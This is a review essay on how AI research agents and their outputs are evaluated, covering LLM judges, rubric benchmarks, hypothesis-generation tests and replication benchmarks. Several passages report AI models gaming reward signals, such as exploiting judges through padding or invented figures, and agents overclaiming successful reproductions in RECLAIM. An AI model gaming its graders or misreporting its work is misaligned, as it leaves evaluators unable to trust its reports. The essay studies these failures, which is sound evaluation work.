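LLM judges do much better when the question is narrow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,615 yes-or-no decisions about research reports, such as whether a report includes a particular date. They took the criteria from ResearcherBench, ResearchRubrics and DeepResearch Bench II. Two groups of people labelled every decision, then settled their disagreements.

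The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that a report meets and on criteria that it fails. A judge that correctly marks 85 of 90 met criteria and 5 of 10 failed ones scores (94 + 50)/2 = 72 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 per cent. The human labellers averaged 94.5 per cent against the final labels, which they had helped to set. Most other recent models scored between 88 and 92 per cent. GPT-5.4 did better on format (95.1 per cent) than on logic (86.4 per cent), which matters because logic is harder to grade by other methods.

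In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models can agree with experts more than experts agree with each other. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three models judged 4,052 pairs of a report and a yes-or-no criterion. The average kappa was 0.694 between a model and an analyst and 0.622 between two analysts.

This may be because the models made fewer slips in the tedious work of reading long reports carefully, not because they understood finance better. Suppose two analysts each make random slips on 10 per cent of evenly split decisions. They will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that slips on 5 per cent will agree with each analyst 86 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Measuring agreement also can't reveal a mistaken belief that all three share.

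Luan and colleagues used this result to remove people from the rest of the process. Models wrote 14,450 criteria from ten systems' reports on 104 real questions. The team kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on each of the ten reports, which left 3,687. They then removed criteria that all ten reports passed or all ten failed, leaving 2,600.

The surviving criteria are easy to apply consistently, possibly because they are shallow. Judges will probably disagree about whether an explanation for missing heat-pump savings is convincing, so the process would discard a criterion about that. The process is also unlikely to produce a criterion about correcting for the weather if none of the ten reports mentions it. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible and informative but have not been independently proven correct.

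Hwang and colleagues tested the choice of criteria. For ScholarQA-CS2, Claude Opus 4 extracts candidate points from several systems' reports and merges them into a rubric. Experts who had just compared reports on a question ranked this merged rubric against one written by people and one written by a model without the reports. They preferred the merged rubric in 70 per cent of its comparisons, the model's in 40 per cent and the human one in 28 per cent. This result favours generated rubrics and conflicts with RubricBench's findings. But the experts were asked to reward comprehensive coverage, which a merged rubric is almost bound to provide, and their preference doesn't show that it contains everything essential.

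Even with fixed criteria written by experts, the choice of judge can change a benchmark's conclusions. In *Autorubric*, two newer judges regraded three agents' reports from ResearcherBench, the benchmark on questions about AI research.

| Agent | Original score (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 70.3 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 69.3 | 69.2 | 81.0 |
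| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 44.1 | 57.9 | 61.8 |

Both new judges ranked Gemini's agent first, while the original judge had put OpenAI's slightly ahead. A permutation test estimates how often a gap this large would appear if the two agents' scores on each question were swapped at random. It would appear 0.3 per cent of the time with Claude as the judge and 21.9 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The same reports and rubric would therefore produce a clear winner with one judge and an inconclusive result with the other.

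The two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5 per cent of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. Both judges are models, so their agreement doesn't show whether either matches an expert. They disagreed about twice as often on criteria about critical analysis (27.9 per cent) as on criteria about depth or listing items (14 to 15 per cent). Their scores for OpenAI also differ by 15 points, so anyone reporting that an agent "satisfies 77 per cent of expert criteria" needs to name the judge.

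### Judging a whole report

Accuracy drops when a judge has to compare or score entire documents. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,944 cases in which experts had judged long texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. The texts averaged about 9,250 tokens. Eight judge models, each tested with up to four kinds of instructions, averaged 56.4 per cent accuracy. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4 per cent.

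These figures come from a stricter test than a simple choice between two reports, so they are not as close to guessing as they look. A judge had to match ties exactly, and Chen and colleagues counted a refusal or a text too long for the model as an error. The gap from Peng's 94.7 per cent is still large. A judge that can reliably check whether a report gives a sample size may be much less reliable at deciding which of two reports is better.

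Rubrics help judges on some tasks. On reports from DeepResearch Bench, average accuracy rose from 54.8 per cent without a rubric to 70.8 per cent with one. On a new set of 640 reports in their original Word format, with tables and figures, it rose only from 41.8 to 47.9 per cent. On medical reviews it fell from about 52 to 48 per cent, so a rubric does not guarantee that a judge will notice what a medical expert would.

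A long report can mislead a judge. In one case, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software and general methods, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. With a criterion that named the orientation problem, the judge would probably have noticed how little the report said about it.

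*DeepResearch RewardBench* contains similar cases. One report on neural networks had no references but gave precise figures, such as a 60.82 per cent reduction in power use. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it for being specific, although its assessment noted that the citations might not be real. In another case, two judges labelled a genuine box-office record for the Chinese film *Nezha 2* as fabricated. They had treated a Chinese unit meaning a hundred million as a billion, which made the figure ten times too large.

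The correct answers in this benchmark reflect model scoring as well as expert opinion. Models first scored the reports with the rubrics from DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench, and three annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them then ranked the reports. The annotators agreed 63 per cent of the time at first and about 85 per cent after discussion, and the team discarded unresolved cases. A judge without the rubrics can therefore be marked wrong for a defensible preference. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two reports in 91.9 per cent of cases but put three reports in the right order in only 47.1 per cent.

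### Length, order and self-preference

It is hard to tell whether a judge is biased towards length or fairly prefers reports that contain more, as with DeepResearch Arena's checklist scores. One approach is to ask judges directly about length. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70 per cent of the artificial chatbot replies labelled too brief but only 14 per cent of those labelled too long. A judge that seldom notices excess length will rarely penalise it, but this result may not hold for research reports, which are much longer than chatbot replies.

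Judges can also become less accurate as texts get longer. Chen and colleagues found this for the Word-format reports and the scientific surveys. They found no steady decline for the medical reviews or the DeepResearch Bench reports, so length alone doesn't explain why judges struggle.

Position bias appears when a judge compares reports side by side. An evaluator can detect it by swapping the reports and asking again. A judge that picks the report shown first both times has contradicted itself. On pairs of medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 55.6 per cent of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 23.3 per cent. Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the advantage of position, but it leaves little information about pairs on which the judge always contradicts itself.

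Scoring each report alone avoids position bias, but in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, judges that did this were on average 24.8 points less accurate on pairs of reports than judges that compared them. This was partly because the judges scoring reports alone gave so many of them exactly 80 or 85 out of 100. Changing the order of the reports changed accuracy by at most about 7 points. Without a detailed rubric, comparing reports in both orders therefore seems the better choice.

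To check for self-preference, Luan and colleagues removed each of their three judges in turn and recalculated the ranking of ten systems. Without the Gemini judge, Gemini's agent stayed third. Without the GPT judge, ChatGPT fell one place, behind a system it had been nearly tied with. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking was 0.988 each time. This suggests that favouritism by individual judges had little effect on the ranking, but the check can't detect a bias that all three judges share, such as one towards the way language models write.

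The regraded ResearcherBench reports also show no obvious self-preference. The Gemini judge put Gemini's agent 3.9 points ahead of OpenAI's, while the Claude judge put it 7.2 points ahead.

### When developers train agents on the scores

A score's agreement with experts may not last once the score becomes a training target. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including exploiting weaknesses in the judge or gaps in the rubric. If the judge overlooks padding and the rubric doesn't penalise invented figures, an agent can learn to produce both. Evaluators could then infer little about the new reports from the correlation they measured on earlier ones.

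In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 8 billion parameters in this way. They built a tree of questions and supporting documents, then had a model write a research task and its rubric from the same tree, so that the rubric would test what the task required. The rubric score made up half of the reward. Citation quality and correct formatting each made up a fifth, and use of search tools made up the remaining tenth.

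Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on ScholarQA-CS2 from 79.5 to 86.0 and on DeepResearch Bench from 38.0 to 43.6. The agent had trained on neither benchmark, so the improvement wasn't limited to the rubrics used in training. But these scores also come from model judges applying similar kinds of criteria, so the gains don't show that experts would prefer the new reports.

The small agent beats OpenAI Deep Research on ScholarQA-CS2, 86.0 to 79.6, even though it covers fewer of the necessary points (86.4 per cent against 91.5) and its paragraphs are slightly less relevant. Its advantage comes from citations, where its recall is 72.2 against 43.1. Citation quality was part of its training reward. Better citations are a real improvement, but whether they make up for the missing content depends on the average's equal weights. On DeepResearch Bench, where the overall score ignores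 citation accuracy, OpenAI's agent leads by 46.9 to 43.6.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how often rubrics fail to penalise false facts. They copied the agent's reports on 750 tasks and put three to five false facts, such as changed names or dates, into each copy. Rubrics from the evidence tree failed to score the original above the copy in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and some search results. In those cases, training would not teach the agent to prefer the true version. The failure rate would probably be higher for reports with a single false fact.

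When the agent trained on about 9,000 tasks, its benchmark scores stopped improving after roughly one pass through the data and sometimes fell with further training. With 18,000 tasks, they kept rising a little longer. This could be because the agent learned to exploit flaws in the fixed rubrics, or because it overfitted, meaning it learned its training tasks too closely and did worse on new ones.

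Changing the judge is a more direct test. In one *Autorubric* experiment, a small model reviewed ten scientific papers, and another model rewrote its instructions using feedback from a Gemini judge. Under that judge, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, just above the 0.82 for instructions written by an expert. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a new set of reviews, the rewritten instructions scored 0.74 and the expert's 0.78. The rewritten instructions beat the originals under both judges, but they beat the expert's only under the Gemini judge. With only ten papers, the differences from the expert's instructions could be chance.

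A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a small model to follow instructions. Its score rose by 0.039 under the judge that had supplied the rewards and by 0.023 under another judge, and the second gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The second judge graded newly generated answers, so part of the difference between the gains may be random variation. The two experiments show why a developer should report gains under a judge that played no part in training, though neither proves that a model had learned to exploit its judge. The developer should also have experts compare reports from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the score rises and the experts see no improvement, the developer should stop using the score as a measure of quality, however well it agreed with experts before.

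## Hypothesis generation: do highly rated ideas hold up when tested?

Experts can judge how well a report covers a literature because the literature already exists. A new hypothesis is harder to grade because nobody has tested it yet, so a panel of experts can agree about it and all be wrong.

Suppose an agent proposes that heat pumps save less than predicted mainly in homes where families start heating rooms they used to leave cold. An evaluator could compare this with the explanation in a published paper and give full marks for a match. But if the paper attributes the shortfall to badly set thermostats, the agent gets a low score even if its own explanation is right. Experts or a model could instead rate how novel and plausible the idea sounds, much as DeepResearch Arena does with checklists for its hypothesis tasks. Then a well-written proposal can score highly even if meter readings would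 refute it. Testing the idea is the surest method, but it can take months or years.

### Recovering a published hypothesis

In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct the hypotheses of 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines. They assume that most hypotheses combine a research background with a few "inspirations", pieces of knowledge that nobody had yet connected with the question. Their example is backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which applies the chain rule from calculus to multi-layer logistic regression.

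A model first extracts each paper's question, background, inspirations and main hypothesis. The benchmark then sets three tasks:

- Retrieval: the tested model sees the question and 75 papers, two or three of which are real inspirations. It picks three papers from each of five groups of 15, then the best three of those 15.
- Composition: the model receives the real inspirations and writes a hypothesis, which gets 0 to 5 points for covering the key points of the published one.
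- Ranking: the model compares the published hypothesis with 15 others built from wrong or incomplete inspirations.

The final three papers GPT-4o selected included 45.7 per cent of the real inspirations, compared with 4 per cent for random picks. The best composition score was 57.5 per cent of the maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the published hypothesis in 81.6 per cent of comparisons. These models are long out of date. Some of the weaker ranking results also provide little evidence about scientific judgement, since Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself on 92 per cent of pairs when the order changed.

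Liu and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model that solved all three tasks perfectly would have solved scientific discovery. The composition task supplies the right inspirations, and the ranking task treats the published hypothesis as the best one, although nobody tested the alternatives and some of them might be true.

Newer models may also have read the papers. To address this, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) filters its papers by the models' knowledge cutoffs, which leaves 152. But it still scores an agent's ideas, experiment designs and papers by how closely they match what the human researchers produced.

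### Scoring a plan against criteria

A rubric can give partial credit to a plan that differs from the published one. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) built such rubrics automatically from 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics. A model divides each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. It then writes the research question from the goal and background, and a reference answer from the method and design.

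Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, drafts ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and the reference answer. The pipeline merges the two lists, removes duplicates and keeps the ten most important criteria. For the heat-pump question, the first list might ask for a comparison between homes with and without a shortfall. The second list might ask for temperature readings in individual rooms, because the paper used such readings to test its explanation.

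Separating the question from the answer stops an agent from scoring well by paraphrasing the task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged that 3.7 per cent of the criteria could be inferred from the question, compared with 11.9 to 34.1 per cent in other datasets. It also wrote the criteria and graded the plans, so a different model should repeat the check.

On test questions from papers released in 2026, the highest scores were 36.6 per cent for the method (GPT-5.1) and 39.6 per cent for the experimental design (Claude Sonnet 5). A plan with a different but equally sound method can fail criteria taken from the paper's solution, so these scores don't mean that most of the plans were bad. The reference answers leave out the papers' numerical results, so the rubric can check whether a plan includes a suitable test but not whether the hypothesis would pass it.

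### Human and AI ideas before and after execution

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a blind comparison of ideas from people and a language model. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing contributed ideas on seven topics about prompting language models, and 79 researchers reviewed both sets. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, with no significant difference in feasibility.

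The competition was uneven, though. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that each person contributed only one idea, and that a person re-ranked the AI ideas in one of the study's conditions. The result therefore compares two ways of producing and selecting ideas, rather than the typical idea from each source.

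In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 recruited researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Participants named topics they knew and then received a random idea, so they couldn't choose the most promising. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, for the same 43 ideas.

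| Measure | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, none of these differences is statistically significant. Most become significant if each review is counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

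Harsher reviewers in the second group should have lowered the human ideas' scores too, but those hardly moved on three of the four measures. A better explanation for the drop in the AI ideas' scores is that reviewers of a proposal often assume that the method will work. Reviewers were excited by one AI idea because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas changed in this way, but leaving them out didn't alter the main result. Selection may also have contributed, because an agent that keeps the most impressive of thousands of ideas will tend to keep some that look better than they are.

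The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ratings don't show how good current models' ideas are. They also cover only prompting methods, which take unusually few resources to test. The more lasting finding is that ratings given before the ideas were executed mostly correlated only weakly with ratings given afterwards. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

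### Comparing ideas with later papers

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with 2026 models. Several researchers have tried a cheaper test, in which they give a model only the literature up to a certain date and compare its ideas with later papers.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, used Llama-3.3-70B to generate 100 ideas with a literature search and 100 without, using papers from before June 2023. A program then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the next 30 months. Each matching paper gets an impact score,

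impact = 0.6 × scaled citations + 0.4 × top venue,

where scaled citations run from 0 to 1 and top venue is 1 for a paper at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea takes the score of its highest-scoring match, or zero if it has none.

The ideas written with a search averaged 0.297 and those written without one averaged 0.119, but a model judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with a search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower on impact (Spearman correlation of −0.29).

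Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. They may, but the test would probably produce a negative correlation even if they didn't, because an unusual idea resembles fewer papers. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The impact score is also crude. The median for ideas written with a search was 0.403, which a top-conference paper gets with almost no citations. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) adds that textual similarity alone doesn't show that a paper carries out the predicted idea.

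*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to the end of 2025, and a judge compared them with papers from 2026 on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18 per cent as well as the papers matched one another. They shared problems and motivations with the papers far more often than approaches or research plans.

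Resemblance to human research was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from 11 reviewers, who assessed 192 documents without knowing their source. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 8.7 |
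| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 11.3 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 11.6 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 20.3 |

Reviewers in this study initially rated the AI ideas below the human ones, unlike in 2024. But the human documents came from finished, published projects, so it is unsurprising that reviewers expected them to succeed. Reviewers also identified 86 per cent of the AI proposals as AI-generated, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. One of the smaller models they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers on presentation, contribution and soundness.

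The review's results partly address the worry about conformity. Proposals that matched a 2026 paper trailed the papers by 15 points on expected success, while those that matched none trailed by 26. This suggests, though not conclusively, that most of the unmatched ideas were weak rather than overlooked, since experts may favour familiar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. They rated hypotheses as more probable and feasible, and were more willing to adopt them, the more the hypotheses resembled their own. No model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure.

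### Testing ideas on computers

Ideas can be tested faster in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and run 288 changes to existing programs on eight tasks. Five models then predicted each change's effect from the idea and its code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, so its predictions and the actual results shared about half their variation. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82 per cent of the time.

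If the predictions and results are both normally distributed, choosing the idea with the highest prediction should bring √0.49, or 70 per cent, of the gain from the best idea. Such a forecast is useful for deciding what to run first. But Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be ones meant to make the program worse, which probably made the direction easier to predict than if every change had been meant to help. In physics, chemistry and biology, *SciPredict* (2026) found that models predicted results on 405 tasks better than people did, but still too inaccurately for reliable planning.

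Yang and Shi (2026) went further in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, making both truth and surprise measurable. They used tables that already contain the results for every design in a fixed set. One table, NAS-Bench-201, covers small neural networks. A hypothesis might be that a certain component helps more when another is missing. Of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind, 198 are true by the study's definition.

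Other models estimate the probability of each claim without seeing the results, and a statistical correction adjusts their estimates. If T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted probability, then a set of claims scores

R = Σ(T − π).

A true claim with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the score, while a false claim with a probability of 0.8 subtracts 0.8. This rewards true claims that other models rated as unlikely, although human experts might have expected them.

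When Yang and Shi optimised a system's instructions for a judge's ratings of novelty and quality, the ratings rose but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 per cent. The optimised instructions banned two types of claim as too obvious, and these were the types most often true. The ban doesn't explain the whole drop, because on the second table, HPOBench, claims of the remaining type also became less accurate: 80 to 96 per cent were true under the ordinary instructions and 35 to 43 per cent under the optimised ones. The result comes from a single optimisation run, but it is clear evidence that pursuing high ratings can make hypotheses worse.

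However, novelty and truth don't have to conflict. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted 30 claims and kept the ten that best fitted a rule favouring claims that were likely to be true but that other models would rate as doubtful. R rose by 1.77 per set of ten, and the share of true claims rose from 79 to 83 per cent. About ten recurring claims accounted for most of the gain, so the method needs testing on other problems.

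### Laboratory tests

Some of the most publicised successes are in biology. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents, proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. According to AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026), 30 experts assessed the proposals, and three of the five drugs the team tested were active against the disease. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that the tests used cells in a dish and that scientists decided which experiments to run.

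With three successes out of five, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The result also reflects both the system's proposals and the experts' selection. To separate the two, the team would need to test drugs the experts had rejected and drugs the experts had proposed themselves. A second Co-Scientist experiment came closer to this. The system's suggestions reduced scarring in small lab-grown liver tissues, while PsyPost reports that drugs aimed at pathways with strong support in the literature did not.

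Other results are mixed:

- In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, GPT-4 proposed pairs of drugs against breast cancer cells. Three of the first 12 beat the positive controls. GPT-4 then saw the results and proposed four more, three of which had some positive combined effect, which is an easier standard.
- *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited three hypotheses from an AI system called Kosmos about radiation biology, and two of them failed.
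- *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that registered its psychological hypotheses before collecting data from people. In one study, only two of its five hypotheses received any support, and that was partial.

A well-designed test that refutes a plausible hypothesis is useful, so a failed prediction isn't necessarily poor research. The successes also involve quite simple hypotheses, which Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) summarises as "this drug will work for that". These successes provide little evidence about whether an agent could explain why heat-pump studies disagree.

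### The case for rating ideas on paper

Testing ideas is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each idea tested, or about $2,660 per idea and $114,000 for all 43, before computing costs and reviewers' fees. Those ideas could be tested with only a computer. In biomedicine, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. If AI systems propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them, somebody has to choose which ones to test.

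A good idea can also score badly because it was poorly implemented. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that AI agents failed to carry out many promising ideas, which added noise to the scores. How much this matters depends on the idea. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 changes, and 58 gave nearly the same result with either model. But those changes were small and precise, and a vague idea leaves far more decisions to whoever implements it.

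Funders and supervisors have to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing before any results exist. An idea with a one-in-five chance of a major discovery may be well worth funding even though it will probably fail, so judging it by its outcome alone would penalise a sensible decision. Outcomes are a fair test only when averaged over many ideas.

These are good reasons to rate ideas on paper, but not to treat the ratings as measures of success. Model judges need particular care, since *AI for Auto-Research* describes two benchmarks in which they were consistently too optimistic about research ideas. A single overall rating can also hide a trade-off. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that, in the expert ratings from 2024, ideas rated more novel tended to be rated less feasible.

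### What each method can measure

| Method | Testability | Novelty | Grounding in earlier work | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a published hypothesis | No | No, because it rewards rediscovery | Partly, through the choice of inspirations | Only by resemblance to work that was published |
| Scoring a plan with a rubric | Yes | Only if the grader searches the literature | Yes, if the grader checks the sources | No |
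| Expert rating on paper | Yes | Yes, within the experts' knowledge | Yes, if the experts check the sources | Only as a forecast |
| Comparison with later papers | No | Partly, if the model couldn't have seen them | No | Whether the field pursued a similar idea, not whether it was true |
| Experiment | Yes | No | No | Yes, under the conditions tested |

An evaluator can therefore use a rubric to check that the heat-pump hypothesis comes with an observation that would count against it, such as unchanged temperatures in the rooms families used to leave cold, and search the literature to see whether anyone has already proposed it. Experts can then estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true and how much it would matter if it were.

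To find out whether those estimates are accurate, the evaluator has to test some of the ideas, including a random sample of those the experts rated poorly. If the evaluator tests only the highly rated ideas, nobody will know whether the others would have done just as well.

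## Empirical validation: the case for grading experiments that were run

DeepResearch Arena's "evaluate" tasks ask for experiments and simulations, but its graders see only the written report, without code, data or output. Wan and colleagues want their framework to cover empirical validation, but for these tasks it covers at most the description of a test.

Suppose two agents receive the meter readings and room temperatures from 500 homes, and both report that newly heated rooms account for 60 per cent of the missing heat-pump savings. One agent fitted a statistical model and the other made the figure up. The Arena's factual score doesn't distinguish them, because a new figure matches no key point on a cited page, and its checklist gives both the same credit for rigour. An evaluator that searches the web can't check the figure either, since nobody has published the result. A grader can establish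 whether the analysis was run, and whether it produced 60 per cent, only by checking the code, data and logs.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a test of 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them, and 59 per cent of the subsequent human reviews of those ten reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

### Repeating published experiments

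An experiment is easiest to grade when the evaluator already knows what it should find, as when it replicates a published paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agents could not use the authors' code and had to write their own, along with a script that ran all the experiments. The evaluators then ran the script on a fresh machine to distinguish real output from results an agent had typed in.

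Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree, which the team wrote with one of the paper's authors. The root is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are its main results, and each leaf is a requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves of three types:

- Code development: the code appears to implement a requirement correctly.
- Execution: the script actually ran a required step.
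- Result match: the output agrees with the paper.

A leaf scores 1 or 0, and everything above it gets the weighted average of the scores below. A small tree for a heat-pump paper might look like this:

| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Main analysis (3) | Compares homes with and without newly heated rooms | Code development | 1 | 1 |
| | Runs the comparison on all 500 homes | Execution | 1 | 1 |
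| | Finds the same share of the shortfall as the paper | Result match | 2 | 0 |
| Weather correction (1) | Adjusts for outdoor temperature | Code development | 1 | 1 |
| | Runs the adjusted analysis | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| | Finds the same adjusted share as the paper | Result match | 2 | 0 |

The main analysis scores 2/4 = 0.5 and the weather correction 1/4 = 0.25, so the agent's total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or 44 per cent, even though it reproduced no results. Partial credit helps a developer see progress, but it makes an average score easy to misread.

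In the main tests in 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0 per cent. People with or studying for doctorates in machine learning also found the task hard. On three of the papers, the best of their three attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code-development leaves and does not run the code. The attempt in the table would score 100 per cent on it. o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev and 24.4 per cent on the full benchmark in a different set-up that kept agents from finishing early.

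Agents still score much higher on Code-Dev, which doesn't run the code, than on the full benchmark. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives Code-Dev scores of 95.1 for Qwen3.8-Max and 94.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the full benchmark, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 29.5 for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 33.7 for the best version of its own system. The full-benchmark scores are from April and involve older models, so running the code doesn't account for the whole gap. But even a score of 95 per cent on Code-Dev shows only that an agent writes plausible research code, and whether that code produces the published results remains untested.

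### Replication results in late 2026

According to Salunkhe and colleagues, recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, which only tests whether agents can rerun other people's code. Their own benchmark, RECLAIM, has 100 papers from a 2025 conference and uses whatever each paper's authors released. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result in advance, usually from the least compute-intensive experiment that still supports the main claim, and set a tolerance and a computing budget.

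The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of results when the authors had released their code, data and trained model. The best rate fell to 27 per cent when agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15 per cent when they had to write the code. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better.

RECLAIM also shows why evaluators shouldn't rely on agents' reports of their own work. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an auditor, traced each reported number to the run that produced it and recalculated results from saved output when necessary. The four agents claimed 128 successful reproductions in 400 attempts, and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 claimed and 27 confirmed. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores,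 and the auditor's verdicts on whether a run had succeeded matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82.

A failed replication isn't always the agent's fault. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the tolerance. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers, so the mismatch could come from the agent, random variation or an error in the paper. In an earlier project, people working without the authors' code reproduced only 162 of 255 papers.

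*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, photonics and computational chemistry. Agents had to use each field's own simulation software. The evaluators reran every submission from scratch and scored only the evidence the rerun produced. They counted a score above 90 per cent as a full reproduction. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 13 full reproductions and an average score of 59.1 per cent. For 71 of the 93 papers, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction.

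The agents averaged 62.7 per cent for building models and 61.8 per cent for running them, but 42.9 per cent for validation, which involves processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. In a task on a component for optical chips, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9 per cent for validation. A simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong device. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) also describes agents as proficient engineers that struggle with the scientific side of replication.

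Even a perfect replication score wouldn't measure all of empirical validation. An agent replicating a paper knows which experiment to run and what it should find, so it can keep changing its code until it gets that result, while a researcher testing a new hypothesis has no known result to aim for.

### Fifteen directions that nobody had followed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) gives agents research questions with no known answer. Ten scientists, recruited mainly through US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. As far as they knew, none had been published, and they thought each would merit publication if done well. One is to find a way to reconstruct functions from fewer measurements than two existing methods need. Another is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half, including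 the noise question, are exploratory, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer them.

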